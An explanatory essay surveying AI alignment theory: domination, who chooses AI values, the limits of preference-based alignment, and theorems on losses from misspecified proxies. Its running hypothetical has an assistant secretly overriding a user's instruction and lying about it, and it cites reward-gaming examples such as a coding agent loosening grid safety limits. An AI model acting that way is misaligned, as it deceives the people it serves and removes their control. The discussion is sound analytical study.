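In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) holds that a person is dominated in a choice if another agent has the power to interfere in it more or less at will. Interference means removing an option, replacing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. His example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets her say what she likes at election time, so that she speaks only because the employer permits it. In an interview with the online magazine Persuasion, he also cited the Stamp Act, a British tax on the American colonies. Parliament withdrew it in the 1760s but declared that it could impose such taxes whenever it wished, so the colonists still had a complaint after the tax was gone.

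Domination is different from expected loss. Suppose the developer of Assistant A could order it to override its users but never would. That power adds nothing to the users' expected loss, but on Pettit's account the developer still dominates them. Replacing a harsh developer with a kind one would lower the expected loss but not the domination. A check on the developer's power, such as a law that users could enforce in court, would reduce the domination. So A's users may be no freer than B's, even though A has done exactly what Nadia asked.

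Pettit's definition is also relevant to Alice's navigation app, which improved her choice by leaving the second-best route off her list. He counts agenda-setting as one way of removing an option, so a developer who hid the route on purpose would be interfering with her choice while making her better off. Every shortlist leaves something out, though, and the complaint of interference would be weak if Alice could see all the routes whenever she asked.

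Without limits, this claim would imply that nearly every software company dominates its users, since most can change their products overnight. Pettit limits it in two ways. First, he is mainly concerned with what he calls basic liberties, the choices that matter for flourishing in a given society, such as managing one's own affairs or communicating with others. Second, people's protection need not be absolute. It is adequate if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference based on anyone's power to interfere. Laws can secure this, and sometimes social norms or the prospect of ostracism are enough. A developer that can only change the colour of Nadia's calendar therefore doesn't dominate her in the sense that matters most, but one that can silently rewrite her letters does, unless she is adequately protected.

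Nadia's ignorance makes no difference on this account. Pettit holds that someone who learns only afterwards that she was in another's power was unfree all along. The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whose rival theory Pettit discusses, thinks the main complaint is about being placed below another person in a social hierarchy. This requires the people involved to be aware of the difference in power. Nadia is unaware of it, so she would probably have no complaint of this kind until she found out.

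### Who chose the values

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists six things that an AI system could align with: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests or values. Assistant A follows Nadia's instructions and Assistant B serves her interests, so each is aligned by one of these standards, and B is misaligned by another. Gabriel sees considerable merit in aligning AI with interests, partly because such a system would not help people harm themselves. But he thinks interests are not enough. Scapegoating an innocent person to avert violence could be in a society's interest, and it would still be wrong for an AI system to do it.

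Gabriel's larger concern is who has the right to choose. Even if a developer discovered the true moral theory, evidence and reasoning would not persuade everyone to accept it. Building it into a powerful technology would then impose it on people who reasonably disagree, which he warns could lead to forms of domination. He therefore looks for a fair way to choose principles and considers three. People could adopt principles, such as human rights, that they already share for different reasons. They could adopt those they would choose behind John Rawls's veil of ignorance, without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Or they could combine everyone's views by voting or a similar method.

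Suppose B's developer decided in a private meeting that sleep matters more than an early start, and that a fair process would have produced the same rule. Every booking would be the same either way, but users could still object to the rule, as citizens might object to a dictator's decree that an elected parliament would also have passed. The secrecy is a separate problem, because Gabriel wants people to keep endorsing the principles after seeing them at work, and they can't endorse a rule they don't know is operating.

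A fair process could also authorise B, since users might vote for assistants that protect their sleep. Gabriel tentatively suggests that people behind the veil of ignorance would want opportunities for human control because they would value their freedom, so voting and the veil could lead to different verdicts on the same assistant. Existing codes of AI ethics offer little help. Gabriel describes a 2019 review of 84 codes that found wide agreement on five principles, including transparency, fairness and privacy, but large differences in how people interpreted them. Private industry had written the largest share of the codes, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America had little part in them.

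### What preferences leave out

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) raises a different objection, about how researchers represent what people want. It criticises the "preferentist" approach, in which researchers treat preferences as an adequate stand-in for values and design AI systems to satisfy them. A preference ranks one option above another but leaves out the reasons. People build their preferences from "thick" concepts such as honesty or health, which both describe and evaluate. Nadia's instruction shows that she prefers the 6 a.m. train, but not whether this is because she misses her brother or because he has been pressing her to come.

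Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that a choice to put career ahead of relationships looks the same in the data whether it reflects ambition or social pressure, and that the data don't distinguish addictions and passing fads from lasting commitments. Economists have tried to correct for this, for example by leaving out choices that people make under addiction or with poor information. Edelman and colleagues reply that preferences alone cannot settle which conditions to exclude.

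The usual reward $R(s_t,a_t)$ is also formally limited, because it depends only on the current state and action. Whether an action breaks a promise depends on what someone said earlier, so this kind of reward can't express the value of keeping promises unless the designers store the promise in the state. The same problem arises with obedience, since whether booking the 8 a.m. obeys Nadia depends on her earlier instruction.

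A utility function over whole histories removes that problem but still has to rank every pair of options, by giving one a higher number or both the same number. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a person who must choose between staying in a democracy where she is at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may find neither option better without finding them equally good. If they were equal, a slightly higher salary abroad would make her prefer emigrating, and it may well not. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments that found pairs of options that people do not rank, and they conclude that utility functions can at best approximate what people prefer. Eckersley's unranked outcomes would allow for such pairs but would leave regret undefined in some cases.

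Preferences seem to be the standard measure. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences instead. However, they drew their sample from papers that cite four influential ones, three of which have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles. A search that started from other papers might have found more variety.

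B's developer could also use this critique to defend B. If preferences are a poor guide to values, the developer can claim that Nadia's instruction came from her brother's nagging and that the assistant served what she really cares about. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead judge the assistant by norms that suit its role, such as the ideal of a good assistant, and that the people affected would negotiate and agree on. A good human assistant might argue with Nadia about the early train but wouldn't lie to her about having tried it. This standard seems to give the right verdict on B, though it depends on an agreement that nobody has yet made. Edelman and colleagues propose computer models that include the reasons behind people's choices, but acknowledge that this work is still mostly theoretical.

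### Writing the wrong into the utility function

The main reply to the idea that these wrongs call for a second kind of loss, separate from true utility, is that true utility can include anything. Neth makes this point in *Against Proxy Optimization* while setting up a model of what happens when people maximise a proxy. He writes that if we care about fairness and justice, we can build those concerns into the utility function, which philosophers call "consequentializing".

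This is easy to do for Nadia. If the journey is worth 20 to her and a secret override subtracts 3, Assistant A gives her 20 and Assistant B gives her 17, so B causes a realised loss of 3. We can calculate regret and expected loss as before, with the harmless wrong now counted as an ordinary loss.

Neth says he isn't defending consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their consequences. He wants a model that people with many different ethical views can use.

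Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, puts autonomy into welfare in more detail. The paper concerns economies with artificial general intelligence, in which AI systems make many decisions for people. It writes the welfare of person $i$ as

$$W_i(x_i, r_i, s)$$

where $x_i$ is what she consumes, $r_i$ lists her rights to make her own choices, and $s$ describes the surrounding institutions, including those that govern delegation and manipulation. Perrier gives two reasons for including the rights. How much good a purchase does someone depends partly on whether she chose it freely and with accurate information, and people also value freedom of choice for its own sake.

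An AI system that chooses for someone is a delegate, $d$, and the person it acts for is its principal, $\pi(d)$. If $U_d$ is the delegate's objective, the gap between the two is

$$D(d) = U_d - W_{\pi(d)}$$

If B's objective counts only the journey, the booking scores 20 on it while Nadia's welfare is 17, so the gap is 3. This subtraction makes sense only if the objective and her welfare are measured on the same scale. If B passes the booking to another system, the total gap is the sum of the changes at each step, so that system could add to B's error or cancel it.

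Perrier uses this model to restate a classic theorem of economics, that under certain conditions a competitive market reaches a state where nobody can gain without someone else losing. The theorem still holds if the economy prices, assigns, regulates or holds fixed everything that affects people's autonomy. The model doesn't determine how much any particular right is worth, but it implies that B makes Nadia worse off. Anyone who accepts the model would therefore deny that she was wronged without being made worse off.

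### Constraints that forbid trade-offs

If the utility function subtracts 3 points for overriding Nadia, a system that maximises it should override her whenever doing so would otherwise benefit her by more than 3 points. Gabriel explains that many moral theories instead treat rights as "trumps" over the general good, or as "side-constraints" on what anyone may do in pursuit of it.

Raising the penalty for an override doesn't turn the penalty into a constraint. With a penalty of 1,000 points, a plan with a 1% chance of an override loses only 10 points in expectation, so the system would accept the plan for a gain of 11. An infinite penalty doesn't work either, because every plan with any chance of an override then scores minus infinity, and one chance in a billion is as bad as a certainty. Since almost no plan has a chance of exactly zero, almost all plans would tie and the function couldn't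 rank them.

Side-constraints also limit what each agent may do itself. Suppose overriding Nadia once would stop another system from overriding two other users. A function that subtracts 3 for each override gives overriding her the higher score, because it loses 3 instead of 6, but a side-constraint still forbids it. Making each assistant count only its own overrides would fix this, but then every assistant would need a different function, and none of them would be the single true utility that the affected people share.

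The more natural solution is to keep the constraint outside the function:

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_{\pi}(\text{override}) \le \delta$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is average true utility, and $\delta$ is the largest chance of an override that people will tolerate, which could be zero. Limiting overrides changes the baseline for regret. If an override would gain Nadia 5 points, an assistant that obeys her has a regret of 5 against the best conceivable policy but zero against the best permitted one. Those 5 points are not a loss from misalignment, because the assistant gave them up to do as she asked.

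Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention constrained maximisation as one way to keep values separate, along with rankings in which one value always takes priority over another. Gabriel is more cautious about such constraints, because programmers have to specify them completely in advance and trained systems tend to respect them only approximately. Perrier's model includes something similar, even though it tries to make autonomy part of welfare. People can trade the rights that have a price, but comparisons between two states of the economy hold assigned and protected rights fixed, which keeps part of autonomy out of the trade-offs.

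### A utility that outcomes no longer reveal

The reply has a second problem, which remains even for someone who would happily trade autonomy for sleep. Assistants A and B produce the same ticket, message and journey, but the revised function gives them scores of 20 and 17. It can do so only if "outcome" covers the whole history, including what Nadia asked for and how the assistant responded. That definition is coherent, but a researcher who checks the booking and asks Nadia about her trip will record 20 both times. To detect the 3-point difference, the researcher would have to compare the assistant's logs with what Nadia authorised.

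She would also need some basis for the number 3. Nadia cannot report a loss that she doesn't know about, and her behaviour may not reveal it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. The person may like apples more, but the purchases fit equally well with a function that gives a utility of one to exactly that sequence. Without limits on its form, a utility function can fit any behaviour. Similarly, if anyone can add a term to the function for a moral complaint after the event, the claim that all losses are losses of true utility fits every possible case without predicting any of them.

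Defenders could answer part of this objection by asking people beforehand how much worse a journey they would accept in exchange for an assistant that never secretly overrides them. The answers would show how much autonomy is worth to people willing to make that trade. Some people would refuse any such trade, so the survey could not assign a value to their autonomy.

### Whether an AI system can wrong anyone

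Someone other than B may have wronged Nadia. In Pettit's account, an agent dominates only if it knows that it has the power to interfere. An assistant can describe the bookings it is able to change, but it is unclear whether that counts as knowledge in his sense. Its developer more clearly meets this condition, because Pettit allows groups as well as individuals to dominate, and a company usually knows that it can alter its own product. On Kolodny's narrower theory, only individual human beings can stand in a relation of superior and inferior, so neither B nor the company could subordinate Nadia.

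Perrier's accounting separates the power to decide from having a welfare of one's own, so a system can make important choices without its own interests counting. It assigns the loss from a delegate's divergence to the principal. This identifies who bears the loss, in this case Nadia, but not who should be held responsible for it.

Who wronged Nadia, if anyone, depends largely on how B came to behave as it does. If the developer designed B to override people, the developer used it to deceive Nadia. If the habit emerged in training and the developer noticed it but released B anyway, the developer wronged her nearly as clearly. If the developer failed to run tests that would have exposed the habit, the wrong is carelessness towards all B's users. An employer that gave B to its staff might share the blame, particularly if it had received complaints beforehand. The case is hardest if nobody could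 reasonably have known about the habit. A branch that blows into a garden doesn't trespass, and if B is more like the branch than like the man who took a nap, nobody has wronged Nadia.

A welfare loss, such as the shopkeeper's in the InstructGPT example, does not depend on anyone being to blame. But if Nadia's only complaint is that someone wronged her, she has no complaint when nobody is responsible. This view therefore applies least to the most accidental kind of misalignment, unless AI systems can themselves be responsible for what they do.

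### Ethics and bookkeeping

Some of these disputes would never change a decision. Suppose one person records B's conduct as a journey worth 17, while another records a journey worth 20 and one override, and would accept an override for any gain above 3. They would make the same choice every time and differ only in how they record the override. The dispute over whether Nadia is "worse off" can be similar. If welfare consists in getting what one prefers, and she prefers that her assistant obey her, then B has made her worse off without her knowing. B has wronged her without reducing her welfare if welfare consists in how life feels. People who hold either view can condemn B equally and support the same rules against such conduct.

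Other disputes are about ethics, because the two sides would act differently. Someone who treats autonomy as a constraint would forbid an override that gains Nadia 50 points, while someone who counts the loss of autonomy as 3 points would allow it. Someone who accepts Pettit's account would pay for legal checks on a developer that everyone trusts. People who care about legitimacy would reopen the choice of B's values even if they expected the same result. If two options are incommensurable, there is a case for leaving the choice to Nadia even when an assistant could calculate a winner.

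How harms are recorded can still affect what other people notice. For example, a company's new assistant might save each of its 1,000 users a little time, worth 0.05 points, but secretly override ten of them, who lose 3 points each. The total gain is 50 points and the total loss is 30, so average utility rises by 0.02 points. If the company publishes only that average, readers who would have rejected this trade-off can't tell that it happened.

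## How large a loss a small error in the objective can cause

The assistant that overrode Nadia differed only slightly from one that obeyed her, and she lost at most three points as a result. Some researchers have proved that when a system maximises an objective that differs slightly from people's own, people can lose nearly everything they value. How much they lose depends on which outcomes the system can bring about and on the shape of their utility function.

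### Objectives that leave something out

The recommender that counted only two of a platform's four attributes is one case of a general model from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. In this model, a state of the world is a list of attributes, each with a minimum value, and people want more of each. Resources are limited, so a state $s$ is feasible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where the function $C$ increases with every attribute. The proxy increases with some attributes and does not depend on the rest, and the system gradually moves the world towards the highest feasible proxy score.

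If the system settles in a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy must be at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy score, so the state would not be final.

This argument holds only if the omitted attributes compete with the counted ones for resources. If a platform needed contented viewers to sell advertising, making them miserable would free no resources and so would not help the system meet its objective.

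Neth gives a smaller example. People care about happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, neither of which can fall below zero. True utility is $x + y$, and the constraint is

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20$$

Each extra point of happiness or beauty takes twice the resources of the one before, so the best state is balanced, with both at about 3.32 and a utility of 6.64. Beauty is hard to measure, so the system maximises happiness alone. This pushes beauty to zero and happiness to about 4.25. For a society that started with both at 3, utility falls from 6 to about 4.25.

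The loss grows if beauty can fall further:

| Floor on beauty | Final happiness | Final utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −1 | 4.29 | 3.29 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

Lowering the floor from 0 to −100 increases happiness by less than a tenth of a point and reduces beauty by 100 points. The system still makes this trade because its objective gives beauty no weight.

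Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the exact condition under which losses like this have no limit. For every utility level $u$, the set

$$\{\,s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \ge u\,\}$$

must be compact, which here means that it includes its own boundary and does not stretch infinitely far in any direction. (The floors play no part in this test.) The condition holds if and only if every incomplete proxy is dangerous in the following sense: for any omitted attribute and any level $u$, however low, a low enough floor on that attribute guarantees that the system will eventually bring utility down to $u$ or below.

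Neth's example illustrates the proof for $u = 4$. Among the feasible states with a utility of at least 4, the one with the most happiness has happiness of about 4.26 and beauty of about −0.26. If beauty can fall below −0.26, the system can lower it a little more and raise happiness past 4.26. Every feasible state with that much happiness has a utility below 4, so the system ends up below 4. In general, compactness guarantees that there is a highest proxy score among the states with utility at or above any chosen level, and a low enough floor lets the system exceed that score.

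The condition fails if some trade-off remains worthwhile no matter how far it is taken. In another of Neth's examples, the constraint is $x + y \le 5$ and true utility is $x + 2y$. Giving up one point of $x$ always allows one more point of $y$, which raises true utility by 1. A system that maximises $y$ alone therefore also maximises true utility, wherever the floors are.

Trade-offs usually turn bad when further increases in an attribute take more resources or add less utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure this with "sensitivity", the utility added by a small increase in an attribute, divided by the resources that increase takes. At Neth's final state, (4.25, 0), resources put into beauty would add 19 times as much utility as the same resources put into happiness. If every attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute rises, the compactness condition holds, subject to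 some technical requirements.

### When the floors are high or utility has limits

Neth has two objections to using this theorem as a general account of how proxies fail. One is that it shows what would happen if the floors were low enough, and they may not be. A society that starts at (2, 2), with a utility of 4, gains from maximising happiness and ends at 4.25. For it to lose, the floor on beauty would have to be below −0.26. Some real attributes have fairly high floors. For example, a video feed can't be less diverse than one video on repeat.

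Neth also objects that the compactness condition excludes any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. If no state can score below 0, every state that meets the cost constraint has a utility of at least 0. Those states extend without limit once we ignore the floors, so the set is not compact. He finds it implausible that proxies fail only if things could get infinitely bad, and adds that unbounded utilities cause their own problems in choices under uncertainty.

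To show that proxies can fail without the condition, he replaces $x + y$ with

$$\sigma(x+y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(x+y)}}$$

which always lies between 0 and 1. This function ranks states exactly as before, so the best state is still (3.32, 3.32), and the system still ends in the corner at (4.25, 0).

However, the loss at the corner is much smaller under the new utility. It falls from 36% of the range between the worst state, (0, 0), and the best to 2.6%, because the curve is almost flat once $x + y$ exceeds 4. With a floor of −10 on beauty, the new utility would fall to about 0.003. People could then lose nearly all of their utility, but the loss could never exceed 1.

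Neth proposes two other conditions. One, "Minimal Balance", requires that at least one omitted attribute is above its floor in every best feasible state. Since the system drives every omitted attribute to its floor, it cannot end in a best state, so its regret is positive. Neth supports the condition by imagining the attributes as people bargaining over a fixed budget. The best bargain would probably give something to at least one of the people the proxy omits.

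Minimal Balance holds in the happiness example wherever society starts, so we can't use it to determine whether people end up worse off than before. We can use "Actual Balance", which requires that some omitted attribute starts above its floor and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the start. This holds from (3, 3), because no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but not from (2, 2). Neth's example is a university department that rewards its members for the number of papers they publish. Having more papers might be worth a small loss of significance per paper, but no number of papers makes up for significance falling to the minimum.

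Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. Once we know that the system drives an attribute to its floor, and assume that this is worse than the start, little remains to prove. The condition is still useful because designers can check whether anything they left out matters so much that no gain elsewhere could make up for losing it. It also applies to bounded utilities, since it depends only on how people rank states. But neither condition gives the size of the loss or how soon it arrives, because the theorem describes only where the system ends up.

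### Objectives that weigh things wrongly

A proxy can also include everything people care about and still get the weights wrong. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider researchers who train a system, test whether its values resemble people's in some respect, and deploy it if it passes. Its power to optimise then grows without limit. In the paper, the system's values are "catastrophic" if expected human value falls to its lowest possible level however the system optimises and wherever it starts. The term is relative, since in some settings that level would be a minor nuisance.

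In one version of the test, the system must value increases in every attribute that people care about. The system then moves towards the frontier, the states in which nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. Cross and colleagues prove that if the attributes have limited ranges, the worst point on the frontier determines how badly such a system can do, because some set of values that passes the test leads it to that point. In their example, a restaurant system that values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction could still serve as many meals as possible and leave every customer dissatisfied.

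In the happiness example, the worst points on the frontier are the corners, with a utility of 4.25. A system that counts beauty could therefore do as badly as one that ignores it, but only if the weight it gives beauty is far from correct. The table shows what happens if the system maximises $x + wy$ when the correct value of $w$ is 1.

| Weight $w$ on beauty | Final state | True utility | Regret |
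|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3.32, 3.32) | 6.64 | 0 |
| 0.5 | (3.74, 2.74) | 6.47 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | (4.18, 0.86) | 5.05 | 1.60 |
| 0.05 | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 | 2.40 |

Halving the weight on beauty causes people only a very small loss here, but the theorem is about the worst set of weights that could pass the test, and any positive weight passes.

### One wrong state

A stricter test would compare the system's rating of each state with people's ratings and allow disagreement on only a small share of states. In an example from Cross and colleagues, two trains approach a junction and a system controls two switches.

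| Setting | People's rating | System's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

The system agrees with people about three of the four settings, and the harm it does depends on how strongly it optimises. Cross and colleagues describe a simple optimiser that multiplies the starting probability of each setting by $e^{kg}$, where $g$ is the system's rating of that setting and $k$ is the optimiser's power, then rescales the results to add to 1. If all four settings start equally likely, the probability of a crash is 25% at $k = 0$, 31% at $k = 1$, 70% at $k = 10$ and over 99% at $k = 50$.

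The same construction works for any finite number of states. If people rate no state as perfect, a test that tolerates even one wrong rating can pass a system with catastrophic values. Such a system could match people's ratings of every state except the worst, which it rates 1 and therefore prefers to every other. With 20 switches there would be 1,048,576 settings, and the test would have to confirm that the system agreed with people about all of them.

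People's ratings are less fragile if some states are perfect, meaning rated 1, because the system cannot rate anything higher. A wrongly rated state can then only tie with the perfect ones, unless the system also underrates all of those. If 300 of 1,000 states are perfect and people use at least three different ratings, a catastrophic set of values must contain at least 301 errors.

This protection is weaker than it sounds. If people rated two trains going straight as 1 and the system also gave the crash a 1, only one rating in four would be wrong, and the system's values would not meet the definition of catastrophic. But the system would rate a crash as highly as a clear run, so the optimiser described above would cause a crash half the time.

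Cross and colleagues also study a world that varies continuously. In this case, a system passes the test if its rating differs from people's by more than a tolerance $\alpha$ in less than a share $\beta$ of the sampled states. A catastrophic set of values can pass however small $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are. The proof takes people's ratings and adds a thin spike at the worst state. If a single number between 0 and 1 describes the world, a spike 0.001 wide affects about one state in a thousand, and a narrower spike affects fewer.

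These theorems prove that such values exist and would pass the test, but not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues describe the spike as "not particularly natural", and expect that the most natural values to pass a strict test would serve people well. Putting a probability on catastrophe would require estimating how likely training is to produce each possible set of values. There is some evidence that machine learning favours simple functions, but simplicity depends on the language used to describe a function, and by choosing that language we can make any particular function as probable or improbable as we like.

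### Why a low error rate does not limit the loss

The STARC theorem guarantees that the loss is small when the distance between two objectives is small enough. These results are compatible with it because a disagreement rate is a different measure of closeness from that distance.

Suppose that the system's rating $g$ is within $\varepsilon$ of people's rating $f$ in every state. If $x_g$ is the system's favourite state and $x_f$ is people's favourite, then

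$$f(x_g) \;\ge\; g(x_g) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; g(x_f) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; f(x_f) - 2\varepsilon$$

People therefore lose at most $2\varepsilon$, however strongly the system optimises, which is why the system that overrated green tea by 0.01 could do so little harm. A disagreement rate measures how often errors occur but does not limit how large they are or which states they affect. In the railway example there is only one error, but it spans the whole scale and affects the worst state.

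The STARC distance does take the size of errors into account. For the railway it is 0.75, on a scale where 1 means opposite objectives, which would be a clear warning. In a larger environment, a single error has less effect on the distance. Suppose a system chooses directly among a million states, people's ratings are spread evenly from 0 to just under 1, and the system's only error is to rate the worst state 1. The distance is then about 0.002, but the system chooses the worst state, so the loss is the full range of people's ratings. The theorem still holds, because the constant in its upper bound is at least 577 here.

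### Means treated as ends

Nobody knows whether training would produce a spike at the worst state. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study a more natural error that common training methods could plausibly cause. For example, someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables and eat them only for her health, but a system that learns from her choices may infer that she enjoys them.

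When developers learn a reward function from people's choices between short clips of behaviour, they usually assume that people judge each clip by the rewards within it. But people also consider where a clip leads. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people do this accurately and each clip shows a single step, even unlimited data will produce the wrong function. It will reward each state for the future it promises, as well as for what it delivers at the time. Longer clips produce a mixture of the two. Apart from scale and a constant, the learned reward is

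$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V$$

where $r$ is the true reward, $V$ is the long-run value of being in a state, and $\beta$ is the degree of confusion.

The example has three states. Waiting is worth 0, preparing is worth −1, and the goal is worth a large amount $M$. While the system waits, each attempt to start preparing succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$. Once preparing, it can either continue or move to the goal, which sends it back to waiting. If $M$ is 20 and $\epsilon$ is 1%, the best policy repeats this cycle and averages about 0.19 per step. A system that prepares forever averages −1 per step, the worst possible result.

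Now let $\beta$ be 7%. The learned reward for each step of preparation is about 0.37, while the cycle averages only about 0.20 per step, so the system prepares forever. With $M = 200$ and $\epsilon = 0.1\%$, a $\beta$ of 0.7% is enough to cause this. Marklund and colleagues prove that, for any fixed degree of confusion, a large enough $M$ and a small enough $\epsilon$ lead to the worst result. Potential shaping would avoid this problem because it rewards the system for entering a promising state but not for staying there.

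The result depends on the goal being hard to revisit and the means being unpleasant in itself but easy to repeat. If the system could always go from waiting to preparing in one step, then with $M = 20$ it would keep repeating the cycle even at $\beta = 100\%$.

Some real tasks seem to have the troublesome structure. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, completing the level ends the game, so a player can reach that goal only once. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent with a learned reward that climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to the goal and stayed there. They also imagine an AI therapist that treats patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, partly by having them resist a compulsion for a minute or so. Cured patients leave, so the therapist can earn more reward by prompting these one-minute exercises forever. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that a provider would probably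 notice and fix this, but the therapist might then fixate on some other step. They have not yet proved a general theorem for complex environments, where the learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of this kind.

### How much a designer would have to specify

Perhaps designers could prevent all these errors by telling the system more about what people want. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information that would take. They consider an objective that scores only outcomes and that designers fix before the system learns about its environment. The true reward lies between −1 and 1, so no loss can be infinite.

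Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ that lies between two baselines. The higher baseline, $V_0$, is the best average reward from a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or of what people want. An untrained robot, for instance, would fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The lower baseline, which we can call $q$, is the average reward people would get if a very capable system pursued an arbitrary objective, plus half a standard deviation. They expect $q$ to be close to zero, because such a system might rearrange the world in pursuit of something meaningless.

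To stay above the threshold, the designer has to supply at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

$$\frac{1}{p}\left[V^\dagger \log_2\frac{V^\dagger}{q} + (1-V^\dagger)\log_2\frac{1-V^\dagger}{1-q}\right]$$

The bracket grows as safe outcomes become rarer and harder to identify. The number $p$ is the chance that a capable system could bring about the outcome that is most attainable on average. A small $p$ raises the requirement because many of the outcomes the designer marks as safe will turn out to be impossible, so she needs a long list of alternatives.

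Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes, which would be far too much to specify. The formula gives totals that large only for extreme inputs. With a threshold of 0.5, $q = 0.001$ and $p$ at one in a billion, the minimum is about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. A designer could easily supply that much, but this is only a lower bound, so more might be needed. For the bracketed term alone to reach a terabyte, $q$ would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion.

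The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. Human values don't fit this assumption, because someone who learns that people dislike one blackout can infer that they would dislike most others. Marklund and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to groups of outcomes, with equal rewards within a group and independent rewards between groups. They argue that $p$ would stay just as small, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. This is plausible for narrow groups, but a capable system could almost always reach some outcome in a broad group, such as all outcomes in which the power stays on and nobody gets hurt. For such broad groups, $p$ is close to 1, and the minimum in the example above falls to about 4 bits.

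The argument is strongest where people's wishes actually consist of many unrelated details. In one of the paper's examples, a coding agent that manages a power grid has to reduce the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, which raises the risk of a serious blackout. Designers could forbid this once they had thought of it, but they would have to think of many other such tricks too.

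### Stopping early or changing the objective

Most of these losses depend on a fixed objective and a system that optimises it without limit. Relaxing either assumption can reduce the loss considerably. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a system that must leave every attribute omitted from its objective unchanged. In Neth's example, a system that starts with happiness and beauty both at 3 and keeps beauty there can raise happiness to 3.58, which brings utility to 6.58, close to the best possible 6.64. But it is hard to build a system that avoids changing things its designers haven't listed.

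People could instead replace the proxy at regular intervals. This guarantees nothing if the system is wasteful, since it might destroy a lot of beauty for a tiny gain in happiness before anyone can react. The safest choice then is to switch the system off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system never wastes resources, people can secure a gain by choosing the most sensitive attributes as the proxy and checking often enough that the system doesn't move far between updates. If the proxy always consists of the most and least sensitive attributes, and the system holds all the others fixed, the world eventually reaches the best state.

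Neth points out that this requires people to measure every attribute and its effect on true utility, and if they could do that, they wouldn't need a proxy. He prefers a more modest rule, under which people stop the system when true utility starts to fall and then look for a better proxy. They would need to know only whether true utility is rising or falling, although even this is hard to tell if the harm appears late or has several possible causes. The system would also have to let people switch it off.

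Limiting the system's power can turn a bad proxy into a useful one. Marklund and colleagues prove this for a system that chooses a probability distribution $P$ over policies to maximise

$$\lambda \times \text{expected proxy reward} \;-\; D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0)$$

where $P_0$ spreads its probability evenly over the best uninformed policies, and $\lambda$ is the optimisation pressure. They show that, however little information the designer supplies, there is some proxy and some $\lambda$ that together do better than $V_0$. The only condition is that some of those uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. Like the fragility theorems, this is a proof of existence, and it doesn't tell designers which proxy or which $\lambda$ to choose.

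### Very good futures and the shape of utility

A small error in values might cause a large loss even if nothing goes visibly wrong. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) imagine a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at any time are wonderfully happy, live almost entirely as they please and no longer fight wars. They argue that such a future could still miss most of the value humanity could have achieved.

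They measure a future's value by comparing it with gambles, and they set the value of extinction at zero. A future is worth half as much as the best feasible one if it is as good as a 50–50 gamble between the best feasible one and extinction. The best feasible future is at the 99.99th percentile of how well they think things could go.

Several flaws could destroy most of this value without anyone noticing. The future might contain too few lives, when a galaxy of flourishing lives could be worth billions of times as much as a single solar system of them. People might treat digital minds as property, perhaps because AI advisers with biased training encouraged them to see those minds as mere tools. They might fill the world with blissful "happiness machines" when knowledge and friendship also matter, or decline to build the machines when only experience matters.

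Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest treating the future's value as a product of many factors. If there are ten factors and nine are perfect, a score of 0.1 on the tenth reduces the product to 0.1, although the average score is 0.91. Ten scores of 0.9 give a product of only 0.35. Both losses would be much smaller if the factors were averaged instead. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that multiplying factors between 0 and 1 leaves out futures worse than nothing, which are easy to imagine.

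Even if only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best, people might reach it by aiming for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) compares this to flight. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but flight is common because engineers aimed for it. A comment in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* also points out that a future could achieve a low share of the best feasible value and still give everyone alive a wonderful life.

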